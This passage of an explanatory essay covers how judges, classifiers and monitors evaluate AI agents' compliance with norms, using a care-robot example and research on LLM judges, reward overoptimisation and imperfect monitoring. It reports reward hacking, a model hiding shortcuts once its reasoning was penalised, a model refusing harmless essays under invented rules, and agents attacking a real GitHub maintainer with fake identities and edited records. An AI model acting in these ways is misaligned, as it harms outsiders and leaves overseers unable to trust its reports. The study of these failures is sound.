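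The researchers tried this in two games. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, 16 agents share a field of red, green and blue berries and can replant any patch in another colour. Each colour grows faster when it fills more of the field, so the agents do best if they all plant the same one. Half of them get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. In *Clean Up with Startup Problem*, agents clear two kinds of pollution, and apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on clearing one kind. In both games, agents have an incentive to eat while others work.

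Agents with the classifier coordinated better than agents without it and earned more in both games, even after subtracting what they lost when punished. In the berry game, the leading colour took up more than half the field on average.

The classifier learned from every zap, whatever the reason for it. A zap freezes its target for 25 steps, and a frozen rival can't eat, so agents also zapped one another to get at food. These zaps entered the training data as disapproval. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may first have learned a pattern as simple as zapping anyone who might compete for a visible berry. Total zapping didn't fall with the classifier added (in the cleaning game it rose), so the gains came from a change in how agents used zapping.

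A few frequent punishers could also have a large influence. Each training batch contained 32 zaps and 1,024 occasions without one, and the two groups had equal total weight in the loss. Ψ(c) therefore tends to exceed 0.5 when context c is more common among zaps than among non-zaps, even if most agents who encounter it don't zap.

Some groups settled on blue, the colour nobody prefers. If agents happen to plant blue early on and zap those who don't work, the classifiers learn to approve of planting blue. The agents then enforce blue planting, which produces more labels of the same kind. These classifiers are accurate because they correctly predict what the group will punish. The model defines a transgression as whatever the group has sanctioned before, so there is no separate norm by which the labels could be wrong.

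The researchers had to stop training the classifiers partway through, after 50 million steps in the cleaning game. When the classifiers kept learning, the group's earnings rose quickly and then declined. The researchers offer two explanations but could not decide between them.

Agents can stop shirking faster than they stop zapping at random. Once nearly everyone is working, most of the remaining stray zaps hit workers, and the classifier learns to recommend punishing workers. Weighting zaps and non-zaps equally may make this worse. If only one kind of behaviour is left and agents zap it at random, Ψ(c) settles near 0.5, the value at which the bonus for zapping begins.

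The other explanation is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses something it had learned when training stops providing examples of it. Once the group has suppressed a behaviour, the classifier no longer receives labels for it. The classifier forgets that the group disapproved, agents stop punishing the behaviour, and it comes back.

The same could happen in the care home. Once the robot has stopped crossing in front of the television, its recent logs contain no objections to doing so, and a classifier that the company retrains every month on recent logs could stop judging the crossing to be a violation. Freezing the classifier prevents this, but its verdicts then won't change when the residents change their minds. Keeping old examples in the training data has a similar drawback, because some of the old verdicts will be out of date.

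### Language models as judges of compliance

A language model can judge compliance from the written norm and the log, without labels for each norm. Researchers have mostly measured these judges' errors on safety rules, such as a rule against giving harmful answers.

Some judges flag too many safe responses. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a way to make audio-language models refuse harmful requests, compares its judge with human annotators on 500 responses. The annotators marked 186 responses unsafe, and the judge missed 3 of them, so m was 1.6%. It also flagged 43 of the 314 responses that the annotators considered safe, so f was 13.7%, and J was about 0.85. The judge seems to have flagged many of these 43 because they touched on a dangerous subject, even though their content was harmless.

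Other judges err in the opposite direction and miss violations. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested judges on whether answers were in line with human rights. One judge, a model called Fanar, missed about 14 violations for every false accusation with one set of instructions and about 20 with another. Adding a few worked examples brought the ratio down to about 5 to 1. Examples changed how readily a judge called something a violation, but they didn't improve every judge's agreement with people. Another judge's built-in safety filter often kept it from evaluating the violating answers, so its verdicts were missing where the company would need them most.

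Judges do much worse on unusual material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on responses from models that researchers had been trying to provoke into harmful behaviour. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance, so J was close to zero. The material was hard by design, because the researchers had kept only responses that a fifth judge had called harmful. People disagreed with that judge about 5,205 of the 6,642 responses. Some of the methods for provoking the models try thousands of times until a judge labels a response harmful, so they collect harmless responses that the judge mislabels along with real violations.

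Wording can change a verdict even when the content stays the same. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which opening a response with an apology shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of translation, using GPT-4o-Mini's answers to 356 requests. Some requests sought advice in regulated fields such as finance, or help with automated decisions, and others were about violence and similar harms. The researchers translated the answers from English into five languages and asked six judges whether each version was safe. The table shows how often five of the judges gave the same verdict across languages, along with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

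| Judge | Advice and decisions: same verdict | Alpha | Violence and similar: same verdict | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 80.0% | 0.58 | 93.8% | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.1% | 0.51 | 97.4% | 0.79 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 87.3% | 0.46 | 94.7% | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.8% | 0.29 | 95.5% | 0.75 |
| Command-A | 98.7% | 0.09 | 94.6% | 0.37 |

Command-A's verdicts on advice appear highly consistent because it gave nearly every answer the same verdict. Assigning the same mix of verdicts at random would have produced almost as much agreement. Alpha can understate reliability when one verdict is this common, but Command-A flagged so few violations that its verdicts give little evidence it can recognise one in any language.

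Claude-Haiku-4.5 labeled most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't advise people in regulated fields. The other judges mostly accepted it. This looks more like a difference in norms than an error, and the study had no human labels to show which judge applied the right norm. The judges are also smaller or older than the best models of late 2026.

### Judging one's own work

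The sixth judge, GPT-4o-Mini, had written the answers, and it gave every piece of advice the same favourable verdict in all six languages. Most of the other judges were nearly as lenient, so this doesn't prove bias, but it may reflect *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own output. The care robot's company would face this problem if the same language model controlled the robot and judged its logs.

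Self-preference is hard to measure because a good model may rate its own answers highly simply because they are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a "gold" judgement of each answer's quality from the judge's score. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) uses human labels and also compares each judge with six unrelated judges. It found self-preference in most pairings of a judge with a model from the same family. Most of its twelve judges also favoured longer responses more than people did.

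*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared 20 models on answers of equal quality and found that 8 favoured their own, 9 favoured others' and 3 were close to neutral. A company therefore has to test the particular judge it uses to find out which way it is biased.

Detailed written criteria don't remove self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favored their own text when they checked answers against lists of specific requirements. One theory is that they do so because they favor predictable text, and their own text is predictable to them. The researchers tested this by comparing only highly predictable answers. A ratio that would be 1 without self-preference was still 1.48 on programming tasks, but only 1.03 on medical ones.

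Disguising the author helps a little. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) looked at cases where a judge prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one. Changing some of the words made this less common, but judges could still recognise their own answers by the opinions in them, even after more of the stylistic clues were removed. If a judge shares the robot's mistaken belief about knocking, it will pass the robot's entries however the company rewrites the log.

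### Training finds the judge's mistakes

The error rates above describe judges looking at a fixed set of behaviour, but as the arithmetic experiments showed, a systematic error can become more common during training. With the KL penalty described earlier, the ideal result of training has a known form:

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) e^(R(a)/τ).

Here π₀(a) is how often the learner chose act a before training, π(a) is how often it chooses a after training, R(a) is the reward, and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. Training multiplies each act's frequency by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescales the frequencies so they add up to 100%.

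Suppose the care robot originally knocks and waits on 70% of its visits to bedrooms, knocks and walks straight in on 5%, and enters without knocking on 25%. The company's judge approves any entry with a knock. Suppose also that approval multiplies an act's frequency by 20. The last column adds a reward for saving time, which multiplies the frequency of entering without waiting by 10, whether or not the robot knocks.

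| | Before training | After training on the verdicts | After training, if not waiting also saves time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knocks and waits | 70.0% | 91.8% | 52.8% |
| Knocks and walks in | 5.0% | 6.6% | 37.7% |
| Doesn't knock | 25.0% | 1.6% | 9.4% |
| Entries the judge approves | 75.0% | 98.4% | 90.6% |
| Real violations | 30.0% | 8.2% | 47.2% |
| Missed-violation rate, m | 16.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

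The judge is the same in all three columns, but m rises from about 17% to 80% because training removes the violations the judge catches and leaves the ones it misses. In the middle column, the robot still behaves much better than before. In the last column, it behaves worse, even though the judge's approval rate has gone up.

*CriticHack* (2026) uses the same formula to predict which outcomes will become more common when a robot trains on a visual reward model, which scores what the robot does from images. The robots succeeded at their tasks more often, but one specific kind of failure also became more common, which a company that looked only at task success would have missed.

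Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" models on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

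One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes best. The other was reinforcement learning. The gold score R followed a different curve for each:

R = d(a − b d) for best-of-n, and R = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The distance d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain disappears at twice that distance. The researchers fitted this curve using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

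Random error can't explain the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy's score were the gold score plus well-behaved, independent noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy's but would never fall. The fall requires errors related to the answers themselves, like the patterned errors in the arithmetic experiments.

A decline isn't inevitable either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. This makes every score wrong but preserves the ranking, so optimisation does no harm. In two recent experiments, performance did decline, but from different points in training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions reached its best gold score, 31.2%, around step 240, then got worse for 360 steps while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In *Better Call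 Reward* (2026), a legal model's accuracy was already falling at the earliest checkpoints, from 0.50 at step 15 to 0.33 at step 45. By the end, its answers had gone from right to wrong on 141 of 320 test questions and from wrong to right on 4. They were also longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

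The most worrying recent result, from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), concerns the gold judge. The study updated the 2022 design, using the language model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and smaller models trained on its verdicts as the everyday judges. When the everyday judges scored answers without reasoning first, every model trained on their scores ended up with high marks from its own judge but poor marks from the gold judge. When the everyday judges reasoned first, the gold judge's marks rose too, and the method seemed to work.

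A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, learned to refuse harmless requests such as writing an essay. In all of the more than 100 examples the researchers inspected, it cited a rule it had made up to fit the request and added a note saying that the refusal was correct. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions to warn against this trick, but the judge still accepted such refusals. So did GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. In a creative-writing test that GPT-4.1 judged, the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

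### Google's accidental penalty

A learner can also satisfy an evaluator by hiding its violations. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting credit for a task without properly doing it) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

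Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and produced no model that Google released. The 61% refers to how often words about such shortcuts appeared in the reasoning. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26% over the same period. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a similar run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

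Google intended the penalty to teach the model not to take shortcuts, but the model learned not to mention them. Anyone who relied on the reasoning alone to catch shortcuts would have missed at least 11% of them at the start and 36% at the end. This loss matters because the reasoning is useful evidence. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* had found that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch far more cheating than one that sees only its actions and outputs. It also found that putting such a monitor into the reward could improve behaviour, at least when training optimised only lightly against it. Dragan and Popa cite the accidental run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

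The care robot's company could make the same mistake by penalising the robot whenever it logs that it didn't wait. The robot might then leave those entries out, and the manager wouldn't find out on Friday that it hadn't waited.

### Defences and their limits

The most direct defence is to collect new labels on what the learner does now. If the manager checked 100 approved entries, she would expect to find about 7 violations before training and about 42 after the training that rewarded saving time. A classifier retrained on the new labels would learn that a knock isn't enough. However, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each new round of human feedback tends to help less than the one before, and that the feedback slows the decline but doesn't end it.

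Labels from people also arrive slowly, so some researchers update the reward model automatically as the learner changes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The paper reports that the learner's internal activity looked different when the learner was exploiting such a fault, and its method feeds that activity to the reward model during training. Continual updating also carries a risk, as in the Classifier Norm Model, where the classifier can forget cases that no longer appear in its training data.

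Several judges are better than one if they make different mistakes. Three judges with m = 0.2 and f = 0.1 each have J = 0.7. If their errors are independent, a majority vote has m = 0.104 and f = 0.028, which raises J to about 0.87. As in the punishment experiments, voting can't correct a mistake that all the voters share. In *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark with judges from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, a judge's preference for its own model moved the average of the three by only about 0.01. But *M-GATE* measured each judge's bias relative to the other two, so it could not have detected a bias that all three shared. Training against a panel will push a learner towards those shared faults.

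The KL penalty is another possible defence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had about the same effect as stopping the training early. Stopping early works only if somebody knows when to stop, and the proxy's score doesn't show when that is. Liu and colleagues found that such a penalty didn't prevent the decline. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that with the penalty, the model still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning now described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

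More detailed instructions for the judge have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues gave a judge specific criteria for each request, which brought its verdicts closer to the gold judge's, but models trained on it still learned to exploit it. *Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out some criteria at random during training to make it harder for the learner to tailor its answers to a fixed list. This can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote down, such as waiting for an answer.

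It also helps to have people read a sample of the learner's responses before seeing the scores. The refusals that both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 misjudged were obvious to the researchers as soon as they read them, because the user had asked for an essay and hadn't received one.

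## What does judging behaviour after the fact miss?

An evaluator that judges behaviour after the fact misses violations that the record doesn't show, and it can mistake bad luck for bad conduct. The strength of this approach is that the evaluator can see how a whole sequence of acts fits together and what resulted.

Some violations occur only some time after the action that leads to them. Suppose the care home expects whoever moves a resident's walking frame to put it back before supper. When the robot moves a frame at two o'clock to get the trolley past, a resident watching has nothing to object to. The violation occurs at supper, when the frame is still in the corridor and the robot is somewhere else. The manager can find it on Friday if the log records both the move and the failure to put the frame back.

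### Rewriting a norm from labelled journeys

*Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for revising norms after judging recorded behaviour. In its example, a highway operator can't see how vehicles make decisions but can record what they do. The operator needs norms that serve an objective, such as low emissions or few collisions. It can't simply prohibit collisions, because these also depend on other drivers and the weather. But if every recorded collision happened at high speed, it can prohibit driving faster than 100 km/h.

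The method works in four steps:

1. The system records each journey as a *trace*, a list of what was true at each stage, such as the vehicle's position, speed and type.
2. An evaluator, human or automated, labels each trace good or bad according to the objective. In the experiments, the label depended on CO2 emissions and travel time.
3. The method uses the current norm as a classifier, sorting the same traces into compliant and violating, and compares the result with the labels.
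4. It generates candidate revisions of the norm and selects from them according to how well they fit the labels.

Each norm is a *conditional prohibition* with three parts, (φ_C, φ_P, φ_D). Once the condition φ_C holds, the norm forbids the state φ_P until the deadline φ_D. For example, a vehicle that enters the second kilometre must not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh. A journey violates the norm if the forbidden state occurs between the condition and the deadline, so only that part of the record matters for compliance.

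A norm that fits every label may not exist. Finding out whether one does is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast on every large set of traces. Dell'Anna and colleagues therefore use a faster, approximate search for a norm that fits better than the current one. In a traffic simulator, their revised norms about speed and safety distance separated good journeys from bad significantly more accurately than the originals did.

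"Accurate" here means agreeing with the labels, which the method treats as true. An invented example shows what happens when the labels are wrong. Suppose only vehicles travelling above 90 km/h emit too much. One evaluator labels each journey by that vehicle's own emissions. Another measures total emissions on the road and labels every journey made while the total is too high as bad. The slowest vehicles travel at night, but most of the moderately fast ones share the rush hour with the fastest.

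| Top speed | Journeys | Labelled bad for the vehicle's own emissions | Labelled bad for emissions on the whole road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 70 km/h | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 71–90 km/h | 30 | 0 | 24 |
| Over 90 km/h | 30 | 30 | 30 |

A limit of 90 km/h matches all 100 individual labels, while a limit of 70 km/h matches only 70. With the whole-road labels, the 90 km/h limit matches 76 and the 70 km/h limit matches 94. A method using the whole-road labels to choose between the two would therefore pick 70 km/h, with 94% accuracy, although this new norm forbids 30 harmless journeys. Dell'Anna and colleagues mention such group labels as a possibility but leave them for future work.

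Random mistakes do less damage, as in the training experiments described earlier. If the evaluator gets a random 20% of the labels wrong, the limit of 90 still matches about 80 labels and the limit of 70 matches about 62, so the method still picks the correct limit, 90.

A newcomer to the highway could not notice the bad labels, because every fine would match the 70 km/h limit. The newcomer would learn that limit correctly.

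### When the outcome becomes the verdict

An evaluator who judges only by results can judge conduct reliably only if the results depend closely on it. Suppose the care robot enters bedrooms 1,000 times and doesn't wait for an answer on 100 of them. A resident is badly frightened on 5% of the entries without waiting and on 1% of the others. If the manager counts every fright as a violation and every entry without a fright as compliant, she finds 5 of the 100 violations and wrongly accuses the robot 9 times. So m is 95%, f is 1%, and J is 0.04.

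Youden's index J is 0.04 here, the difference between 5% and 1%. When an evaluator judges by outcome alone, J always equals the amount by which a violation raises the chance of a bad outcome. Many norms exist to prevent things that rarely happen, so their J will be tiny. In this example, the penalty would have to exceed 2/0.04, or 50, to outweigh the gain of 2 from entering early.

Most managers also look at what the robot did, but knowing the outcome can change how they judge it, which is called *outcome bias*. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, after something has happened, that anyone could have seen it coming. If the log shows that the robot waited four seconds after knocking, the manager may consider that ample on a quiet day but careless on the day a resident fell. She may also excuse a real violation because it happened to end well. One precaution is to give her the log with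 the fall removed and ask her to judge the robot's conduct first.

A bad outcome also doesn't identify the act that broke the norm. If a resident falls on Wednesday evening, the log for that day might contain 40 acts by the robot, one of them a violation. A company that trains the robot to do less of everything it did that day penalises 39 compliant acts along with the violation. Over many days this can average out for most compliant acts, because they also appear on good days, but not for an act that nearly always accompanies the violation. If the robot says good morning whenever it barges in, and seldom otherwise, it may learn to stop saying good morning.

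### Records that can't settle the question

Sometimes the record is too thin for any verdict, however careful the evaluator. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, give an exact account of when this happens. They describe a monitor by the yes-or-no questions it can answer about each moment. Two sequences of events look the same to it if they produce the same answers throughout. The monitor then has three possible outputs:

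- *true* (a violation), if every sequence that looks like the recorded one breaks the norm;
- *false*, if none of them does;
- *undefined*, if some do and some don't.

In their example, a road has a speed limit of 60 mph, cars travel at 60, 70 or 80, and the camera can only detect whether a car is going faster than 70. It identifies a car at 80 as a violation, but it can't distinguish 60 from 70, so its output for both is undefined. The camera therefore can't confirm that a driver complied, even when the driver kept to the limit.

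One remedy is a better camera. Where that costs too much, Alechina and colleagues compute the closest norm that the existing monitor can enforce without ever punishing anyone unfairly. For a prohibition with condition c, forbidden state φ and deadline d, the replacement is

(c, P(φ), d) → (c⁻, P(φ⁻), d⁺),

where P marks a prohibition. The minus sign narrows a description to the cases where the monitor's answers guarantee that it holds. The plus sign widens it to every case where it might hold. The new norm therefore applies only when the monitor can be sure that the condition was met, forbids only what it can be sure was forbidden, and lapses as soon as the deadline may have passed. On the road with the weak camera, the replacement norm is "don't exceed 70".

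The paper proves that no other norm of this form can catch more violations of the original using the same questions without producing false accusations. In the terms used here, f is zero and all the error is in m. The computation can be slow, because n questions can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations of answers, which is more than a million for 20 questions.

The care robot's judge, which passes any entry that begins with a knock, may be doing something similar. Suppose the robot's microphone can't pick up an answer from behind a closed door. The robot knocks before 100 entries, then waits for an answer in 80 and walks straight in on the other 20, but the log looks the same for all 100. If the judge calls them all compliant, m is 100% and f is zero. If it calls them all violations, m is zero and f is 100%. J is zero in both cases. Giving no verdict would be better, because it at least wouldn't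 teach the robot that walking straight in is fine.

Recording when each action happened would help the judge identify some violations. If the robot opened the door within a second of knocking on 10 of those 20 occasions, nobody could have answered in time, so the judge can safely mark those 10 as violations. This raises J on these entries to 0.5. But the judge is now applying the norm "don't enter within a second of knocking", and a robot trained on its verdicts could satisfy that norm by waiting just over a second before entering.

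Alechina and colleagues give a human example of the same gap. A university wants lecturers to return proper feedback by a deadline. Software can't easily check whether feedback is proper, but it can check for a grade and a minimum amount of text. A lecturer who learned the norm only from the software's reminders would learn to enter a grade and just enough text to pass the check.

### Filling in what nobody recorded

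An evaluator can try to reconstruct the missing acts from what came before and after them instead of weakening the norm. Suppose the log records the robot by the kitchen door at ten past three and by the window five seconds later, with no entries in between. The route behind the sofas takes at least twelve seconds, so the robot must have crossed in front of the television. Without knowing the room, the evaluator could not have ruled out the sequences of acts that comply with the norm.

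Say the robot crosses the screen 20 times during the quiz and a camera records 8 of the crossings. If the timings prove another 6, the detection rate rises from 40% to 70%, with no false accusations as long as the floor plan and the clock are right.

On the other 6 occasions the robot took longer, so it could have used either route. The manager could assume that it took the shorter one, as it usually has. She would catch more violations, but she would also accuse the robot of crossings it didn't make. These false accusations would become more common as the robot learned to go round. An evaluator who relies on past habits to reconstruct behaviour can therefore penalise the robot for the change the penalties are meant to produce.

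### The violations that come to light

Incomplete records usually lose some kinds of violation more often than others, which makes them a bigger problem than if they lost every kind equally often. For example, a robot's log is less likely to reveal violations that the robot conceals, perhaps by leaving out an entry, than violations it records openly.

| | Real violations | Detection rate | Found |
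|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Concealed | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 45% | 90 |

Half of all the violations are concealed, but concealed violations make up only 10 of the 90 that were found, or 11%. A manager who studied the found cases to learn what was wrong with her robot would conclude that concealment was a minor problem.

Training on the found cases would make this worse. A classifier would receive 90 of the 100 concealed violations labelled as compliant, and would probably learn to pass them all. If the company penalises the robot directly, with L = 3, the average penalty is 2.4 for a visible violation and 0.3 for a concealed one. The robot gains 2 from each violation, so it has reason to give up visible violations and keep committing concealed ones. If it switched completely, it would still commit 200 violations, but the manager would find only 20 instead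 of 90, and judging by her records, the training would seem to have worked very well.

A search can also miss violations if it leaves out the transcripts that contain them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left some connected. An AI agent helped select roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and a scan of these found three incidents. The selection had missed a set of transcripts from connected tests. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them.

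The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. This process found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. The result is reassuring about incidents like those four, but less so about any kind that Claude wouldn't recognise as a violation, because Claude was judging its own behaviour.

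### An attack that a traffic alert revealed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had an incident of its own in July 2026 while testing how well AI agents could find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' maximum capability, it allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

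On 28 July, a security alert showed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff soon discovered that an agent had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The conduct had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. The agent had used Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. The alert came from general security monitoring rather than a check for attacks by agents, so a similar attack over an ordinary connection might not have set it off.

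AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, containing more than 212,000 messages, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. It found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Reviewing the runs that had raised no alarm largely removed the selection problem within this evaluation. The problem remained for earlier evaluations, which AISI also began auditing.

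The review could reconstruct events that no single witness had seen. The agent researched the project's maintainers, submitted its code, and invented several people to press a maintainer into approving it. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Anyone who visited the GitHub page afterwards would have found the edited version, but AISI had its own record of the run. A reviewer who judged each run alone would also have missed a connection between separate tests. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them.

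It is harder to say where in the sequence the violation began. In later simulated tests, AISI's researchers divided such attacks into five stages. The earliest stages, which start with investigating an outsider, affect nobody outside the exercise. The agent begins to affect outsiders when it creates a fake identity, and in the last stage it tries to deliver malicious code.

The outcome alone would have been a poor guide to the incident's seriousness. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI treated the incident as serious, partly because in several cases only human vigilance had prevented success.

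AISI's own mistakes make the agents' behaviour harder to judge. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had assumed models with alignment training wouldn't need that instruction. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the correct instructions, so the faulty description doesn't fully explain the misbehaviour.

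### What the replays added

A record of an agent's actions can't show what it would have done if it had known more. During the attack, Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scene to test whether it had made an honest mistake.

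During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its earlier work with a summary because it can keep only so much text in view. For the replays, the researchers produced such a summary from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued from there, with another AI model simulating the internet so that nothing Mythos 5 did could reach anyone.

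Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. But when the researchers stopped and asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to say more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of a further 25 replays in which the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack.

These results are evidence against the explanation that the model simply had the facts wrong. A penalty or correction that only taught it that the person was real would probably have changed its answers more than its conduct. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what models said and what they did was clear in only three models,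 all Anthropic's.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers' projects contain one. Another was that the date was 2026, though that was the real date. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that allowed the model to carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded task completion too strongly, but they didn't have the training details needed to test this.

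To see whether the incident was a fluke, they also ran eight models through 100 similar invented scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning for not doing so.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
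| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores, so an evaluator who looked only at outcomes would rate them equally. But GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so it might well attack if the attack were easier.

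### What stayed uncertain

The replays don't show what Mythos 5 believed in July. They rely on its written reasoning and its answers to questions, which the researchers acknowledge they have no clear way to verify. The replays also differed from the incident. The original summaries described real people as "personas" and parts of the real world as simulated, and the researchers reworded these passages before every experiment. In the original run, the agent was therefore guided partly by its own misleading account of what it was doing.

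The researchers used Opus 5 to classify every model's behaviour, including its own. Studies of self-preference suggest that a judge can miss the same things as a model whose blind spots it shares. The most striking findings here, however, concern Mythos 5 rather than Opus 5.

It is also unclear whether the newer models have learned the norm better. Mythos 5 considered that the invented scenarios might be a test of its alignment in only 2% of samples. Anthropic's later models, which attacked far less, suspected this much more often. Their restraint could come from better training or from noticing the test, and Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't separate the two. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right. GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite problem, because it stated in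 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated and might act differently when it believes that the internet is real.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) agrees with AISI on the basic facts. It counts nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs as going beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people. Anthropic's September assessment of its own four incidents had identified two recurring faults, biased reasoning about whether the internet was real and recklessness in pursuit of a task. The first is close to what Järviniemi and colleagues call motivated reasoning.

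What a company should train depends on what Mythos 5 believed. If the model knew it was attacking a real person, the evaluator should penalise the attack and the lies. If it had convinced itself otherwise, the fault came earlier, in how it weighed the evidence, and penalising only the attack would leave that habit in place.

*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that AISI has since started monitoring evaluations as they run and controlling internet access more tightly. Live monitoring will help with conduct that looks wrong at the time, but it may not help when the agent has a plausible excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning had already justified what it was doing.

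## Whose norms do the evaluators represent?

Evaluators judge compliance by their own norms, and companies and researchers rarely choose evaluators who are representative of the community. Even a panel that is honest, attentive and fully informed about what happened can therefore teach the learner a norm that differs from the community's.

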